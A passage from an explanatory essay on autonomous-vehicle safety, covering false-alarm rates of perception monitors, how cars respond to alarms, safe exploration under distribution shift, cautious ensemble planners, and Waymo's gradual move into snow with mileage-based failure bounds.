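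A car on the road could not use this test as it stands, because it has no intact image to compare against. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, or training a small program to recognise explanations that tend to accompany bad paths. The model would also have to run much faster. It took 8 to 15 seconds per input on a data-centre graphics card, and a car at 30 m/s travels 240 m in 8 seconds.

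### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose perception is degraded in 0.1% of driving minutes, and a monitor detects 95% of these minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 are degraded and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 minutes, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are real. Someone who drives an hour a day would get a false alarm every two days or so and a real one about every two and a half weeks.

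Alarms for unreliable perception often look more accurate in tests than they would be on the road, because degraded cases are more common in tests. In the Alpamayo study, 83% of the alarms were correct, but 44% of the cases had a path deviation above the threshold. If such cases made up 0.1% of driving and the alarm's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

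After many false alarms, a driver may ignore the next alarm, and a driverless car that brakes at every false alarm annoys its passengers and endangers the cars behind it. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to raise the threshold at which the monitor reacts. The table shows the effect of raising it if the monitor's scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in good and degraded conditions.

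| False-alarm rate | Degraded minutes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 10 | 86% |

With the highest threshold, drivers can trust the alarms, but the monitor misses 40 of the 100 degraded minutes. It also detects the other 60 later. As a car drives into thickening fog, the monitor's score rises gradually and takes longer to reach a higher threshold. Waiting for signs of degradation to persist before raising an alarm also delays the response, and a car at 30 m/s travels 90 m during a three-second wait.

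At 30 m/s, an alert one second before impact leaves the car 30 m to stop. That is less than half the 64 m braking distance calculated earlier, so even a car that brakes instantly hits the obstacle at about 79 km/h. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react doesn't brake before the impact. An alert this late may still count as a success in the monitor's statistics, so a test should also record how early each alert comes.

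Better information about the surroundings can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. In an area with reported fog, perception might be degraded in 20% of minutes instead of 0.1%. With the same error rates, 96% of the monitor's alarms would then be correct. A car could therefore use a low threshold where the weather report or other cars indicate fog, and a higher one elsewhere.

### Responding to an alarm

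A car's response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a needless response would do. If 9% of alarms are real, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents is more than about 11 times as bad as the delay. An emergency stop on a motorway needs much stronger evidence. Antonante and colleagues add that faults differ in severity, so identifying the faulty component helps the car choose a response. Mud on a rear camera may only rule out lane changes, while losing the front lidar may force the car to stop.

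Slowing down is usually the best response to a weak alarm. Reducing speed from 30 to 20 m/s shortens the braking distance from 64 to 29 m and gives the sensors more time to observe each object. On a fast road, though, a car driving far below the speed of traffic may be hit from behind.

Driverless cars can ask remote staff for help. This works well when the view is clear but the situation is strange, because a person can interpret an officer's gestures or a confusing set of cones. It helps less in fog, since the remote worker receives the same poor images. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 m before receiving it, so the car must first slow down or stop. One fog bank can also trigger alarms in many cars at once, creating a queue for help like the one that delayed Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage.

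A driver-assistance system can hand control to its driver, which is most useful when the problem affects only the car's sensors. If mud covers a camera, the driver may still see clearly through the windscreen. In dense fog, the driver sees little more than the cameras do, and a sudden handover also risks a startled reaction.

If none of these responses is enough, a driverless car should try to reach a minimal risk condition. Depending on the road and the fault, that could mean leaving at the next exit, pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in its lane. Better stopping places usually require more driving, so the car has to keep relying on perception just after an alarm has indicated that it may be unreliable. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 15 seconds and 225 m. To cover that distance safely, the car needs either a sensor that still works or a stored map and a recent record of surrounding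 traffic, which soon goes out of date as other vehicles move.

Stopping is dangerous when other drivers can't see the car in time. In fog with 50 m visibility, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can avoid a stationary car only at speeds up to about 65 km/h. If the traffic behind is faster, a car that stops in its lane is likely to be hit, so driving on slowly to the next exit may be safer. Tunnels, railway crossings, and junctions that fire engines need to use are also bad places to stop. But after a collision, moving to a supposedly safer place can be more dangerous than staying put, as in the Cruise dragging crash.

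A car can avoid some of these dilemmas by using different thresholds for different responses. It might slow down at the low threshold, where most alarms are false, and stop only at the high one. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, it can stop within 16 m, so it has more time to choose where to stop if the high threshold is reached.

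## How can a car be brought into a new environment without endangering people?

Most methods for correcting badly set sensor weights need recordings of the conditions in which the weights are wrong. The fusion network ASF could learn to rely less on a snow-blocked lidar because someone had driven through snow with the sensors running. To get such recordings, a company has to drive its cars in conditions that their software may handle badly, on roads shared with other people. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, describes this as a dilemma for both animals and robots, which learn from experience and inevitably make mistakes while gaining it.

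### Two problems that meet on the road

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration and distributional shift as separate research problems. Safe exploration means ensuring that the actions a system takes to learn don't cause harm that outweighs the value of what it learns. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means avoiding bad decisions, especially silent and unpredictable ones, when the input differs greatly from the training data. The robot could face this problem without trying anything new, because methods it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

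As with the robot in the factory, the company experiments by deciding to send a car into fog for the first time, even though the car's software doesn't try random manoeuvres to see what happens. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) applies both definitions to a system's first run in a new environment. It notes that earlier research on such moves mostly tried to reduce how much new experience a system needs, and did not investigate what could go wrong before the system had adapted.

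Methods for safe exploration usually have to predict which actions are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that learns to fly but has a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. The routine protects the helicopter only if it measures its height correctly. A car's safety rules likewise depend on its perception, which can become unreliable in a new environment.

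Suppose a car may drive on only if the probability of a pedestrian ahead is below 10%. In the earlier example of a pedestrian whom the lidar misses in fog, software using clear-weather sensor weights calculated 8% instead of the correct 59%, so this rule would let the car continue. A limit of 5% would stop the car, but on clear days it would also stop the car at about one place in twenty, nearly always for a false alarm. Amodei and colleagues warn that safety checks based on trained networks "may fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data.

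### Learning under a limit on harm

Constrained learning turns such a rule into a mathematical problem. The software looks for the behaviour that will

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where r is the reward at each moment, such as progress towards the destination, c is the harm, d is the limit on harm, and E denotes the expected value. If the software simply subtracted harm from reward, enough progress could make up for a collision. The separate limit prevents this. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise

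E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)

and to raise λ, the price of harm, as long as the harm exceeds the limit.

Limiting harm requires measuring it. Collisions are too rare and too serious to learn from, so a practical system would count warning signs, such as passing too close to a pedestrian. It would normally count them with the car's own sensors. If the car registers only 20% of pedestrians in fog, learning can settle where the registered harm equals the limit but the real harm is five times as high. Better optimisation can't correct this error, but an independent count could, for example by a trained observer in the car.

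A limit on average harm also leaves rare conditions almost unprotected. Suppose the limit is one serious error per million miles, and the car makes 0.5 per million in clear weather. If fog makes up 0.1% of the driving, the car could make a serious error every 2,000 miles in fog and still stay within the limit. A separate limit for fog would prevent this if the software recognises fog.

### Planning with several models

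Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed a planner that becomes more cautious when its models disagree. They train several models on different random samples of expert driving. For a scene x and a possible path y, model k estimates how likely an expert would be to take that path, written q_k(y | x). Leaving aside a term for the destination, the planner chooses

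y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x),

which is the path whose lowest score is highest. For example, three models might give cutting straight across a roundabout relative scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.01, and driving round it 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A planner that used only the first model would cut across. The lowest scores are 0.01 and 0.3, so the cautious planner drives round. A milder version averages the logarithms of the scores. It makes the same choice here, because one score near zero pulls that average down sharply.

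The researchers trained their planners in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, using the simulator's autopilot as the expert. They then tested the planners on road layouts and traffic not found in that town. The table shows the percentage of trips in which the car reached its destination without having an accident or breaking a traffic rule.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
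|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| Several models, highest score counts | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 50.9 |
| Several models, average counts | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| Several models, lowest score counts | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |
| Older method, given the true positions of everything | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |

Using the lowest score more than doubled the success rate in roundabouts, though the planner still failed on most of those trips. The gain came from caution rather than the number of models, since the version that used the highest score did worse there than a single model. Correct perception isn't enough, because the planner in the last row received the exact state of the simulation and never completed a trip with a roundabout.

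Driving in another town can also be a weak test of how a car handles unfamiliar conditions. Filos and colleagues point out that two earlier planners had completed nearly all their trips in a second simulated town. In roundabouts, the same planners completed only 8% and 20% of their trips.

None of these tests included a change in weather or a damaged sensor, so they don't show whether the method works when sensor weights are badly set. Like any ensemble, the planner can't detect an error that all its models share.

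#### Bringing in an expert

Filos and colleagues extended the planner so that an expert takes over when the models disagree too much about the chosen path, measured by whether the variance of their log scores exceeds a threshold. The software records the expert's actions and uses them to update the models. To check the warning, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method that had ended in a crash and examined the scores from four seconds earlier. Disagreement between models was a useful warning, but a single model's score was not. On the hardest routes, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations.

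The expert in these tests was again the autopilot, which responds at once and is never distracted. If a warning came four seconds ahead, a driver who needs three seconds to look up and react would have only one second left to act. Updating the models on the road can also make them forget earlier skills. The researchers acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

### When should a system ask?

Help matters most where a single error is irreparable, because trial and error can't work there. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of an agent (a system that chooses actions) with two options. One permanently leads to a high reward and the other to none, and the agent can't tell them apart beforehand. No method of learning from its own attempts can guarantee a good result, because the agent finds out which option is which only after making an irreversible choice.

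Plaut and his collaborators tested requests for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when to do so. An ensemble and a measure of distance from the training data did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Two simpler rules did best. Under the first, the agent asks for help when no action has a high probability, and under the second, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works in CoinRun because an agent that has missed the coin loses nothing by playing on until it asks, but a car that has missed a pedestrian doesn't have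 time to wait.

Disagreement between models was useful to Filos and colleagues but not here, perhaps because a roundabout looks unlike anything in the training town, whereas the moved coin is a familiar object in a familiar setting. The cones that closed freeway lanes to Waymo's cars are probably more like the coin.

Plaut also reports a proof that asking for help can work in principle, even when errors are irreparable. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method but asks a mentor when a situation differs too much from all earlier ones. Over time, the rate of questions approaches zero, and so does the average amount by which the agent falls short of the mentor. For example, if the number of questions equaled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate would drop from 1% to 0.1%.

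The proof requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A car would have to calculate similarity from its sensor data. If fog removes a pedestrian's echoes, the lidar data may closely resemble data from an empty street, so a car that relied mainly on lidar could fail to ask for help.

Another result covers agents that have no mentor but can either follow what they have learned or fall back on a safe action that earns nothing. Such an agent uses its learned behaviour only in situations close enough to its training that a mistake can't do much harm, and otherwise falls back. The guarantee assumes that results worsen gradually as situations become less familiar. That may be true of rain, but a wet road at 1 °C can be sheet ice at −1 °C, and a few extra centimetres of water in a dip can stop a car.

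### Waymo's move into snow

Companies also start from familiar conditions and extend the operational design domain step by step. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes this process for snow. The company collects data from drives in many kinds of snow, adapts a single system for all its cities, and tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. It then opens the service with rules for the local conditions in which the cars may operate. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles in total.

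The process has been slow. Waymo (2017) dates its first cold-weather tests to 2012. The Colorado Sun reported that in Denver, Waymo employees began by mapping the streets with a driver behind the wheel. In July 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that driverless operation would soon begin there, first for employees. Public rides followed in September, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

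Waymo's September launch in Denver took driverless cars to a new city, but apparently not yet into snow. Denver gets about 140 cm of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served, gets less than 13 cm. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. Waymo was still testing them in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

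#### What each step can miss

Engineers can replay recorded drives without risk to anyone, but the recordings contain only conditions the cars encountered. A Waymo employee quoted in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* said that snow is often less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent. Recordings also can't show the results of actions nobody took. Careful drivers slow down in fog, for example, so few recordings show what happens when a car doesn't.

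Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Waymo uses it to prepare for events such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. But a simulator includes only the effects its developers thought of, at strengths they chose, and some of those strengths are as uncertain as that of fog's lidar echo. Amodei and colleagues suggest using simulation to learn what is dangerous and then acting more conservatively in the real world.

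On closed courses, Waymo makes its cars lose their grip on ice. This is a form of what Amodei and colleagues call bounded exploration, like letting a small drone experiment high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it. A fence keeps the public away even if the car weights its sensors incorrectly. However, engineers choose the hazards, so the tests leave out any they didn't think of.

Supervised drives on public roads expose a car to unexpected situations, but they are safe only if the supervisor is watching, as Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe showed. When a supervisor intervenes, engineers can only estimate afterwards whether the car would have coped alone. A test season may also lack the weather engineers need. Westword reported that Denver had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century during Waymo's test season. Waymo told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would prepare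 the whole fleet (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). That is plausible for snow on a lidar, which is much the same anywhere, but less so for how Denver clears its streets and how its drivers behave on ice.

Opening a service gradually limits harm because the cars drive fewer miles. If cars fail once every 50,000 miles in snow, 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will have about one failure in 25 days of snow, and 1,000 cars will have about 50. But companies mostly define the stages by where the cars drive and who can ride, and new weather can arrive in a city where the service is already open to everyone. In November 2026, Waymo cars blocked junctions after stopping in flooded San Francisco streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Months earlier, the company had recalled its fleet for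 driving into floodwater elsewhere.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service for a day, and again on 23 November before more storms. Pausing protects people, but a company would have to send out supervised cars during a storm to learn how they handle it.

According to The Next Web, authorities in the European Union approve a car's operational design domain, including its weather limits, and the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches those limits.

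### How many miles are enough?

Before a company expands a service, it needs to estimate how often its cars fail in each condition. If r is the failure rate per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is about exp(−rn). When r = 3/n, this probability is exp(−3), or about 5%, and it is lower for higher failure rates. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles without a failure, and call this the rule of three.

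Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, reports that the company's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. The calculation assumes that they had no failures over that distance, although they did have some, and that dense fog made up 0.1% of the miles. The table also includes the 271.3 million miles Waymo reports through June 2026 and an assumed 50,000 miles in snow.

| Miles without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
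|---|---|
| 170 million in all conditions | One in 57 million miles |
| 170,000 in dense fog | One in 57,000 miles |
| 271,300 in dense fog | One in 90,000 miles |
| 50,000 in snow | One in 17,000 miles |

The bound for fog is a thousand times weaker than the overall one, so even a perfect overall record is poor evidence of how the cars perform in fog. Tesla estimates that the US average is one major collision in about 699,000 miles. After 170,000 clean miles in fog, a rate 12 times as high would still be possible. The cars would need 2.1 million miles in fog without a major collision to bring the bound down to the average. If fog makes up 0.1% of all driving, that means 2.1 billion miles in total, or about ten years at Waymo's stated pace of 4 million miles a week. A single collision would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The US average may be too strict a standard, since people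 probably crash more often in fog too.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the rule treats every mile as an independent trial. The 170,000 foggy miles might come from 100 mornings in one city. If a failure depends on the kind of fog, the number of mornings matters more than the number of miles, and a failure could occur on up to 3% of such mornings. The bound also applies only to the software that drove those miles. An update can introduce new faults, as Waymo's did with school buses.

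Waymo's published comparison with human drivers provides almost no evidence about driving in snow, because the 270 million miles it analyzes were driven in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent.

The rule of three gives the highest rate that a clean record can't exclude, not the most likely rate, and it ignores what engineers learn from simulation and closed courses. Companies can also count events that are more common than crashes. If supervisors intervened 40 times in 20,000 foggy miles, the company would know the intervention rate to within about a third, but it would still have to judge how many interventions prevented a crash. Companies can also deliberately test in fog. Fifty supervised cars that each drove 100 miles on 40 foggy days would cover 200,000 miles, more than the foggy miles assumed for the whole driverless fleet by the end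 of 2025.
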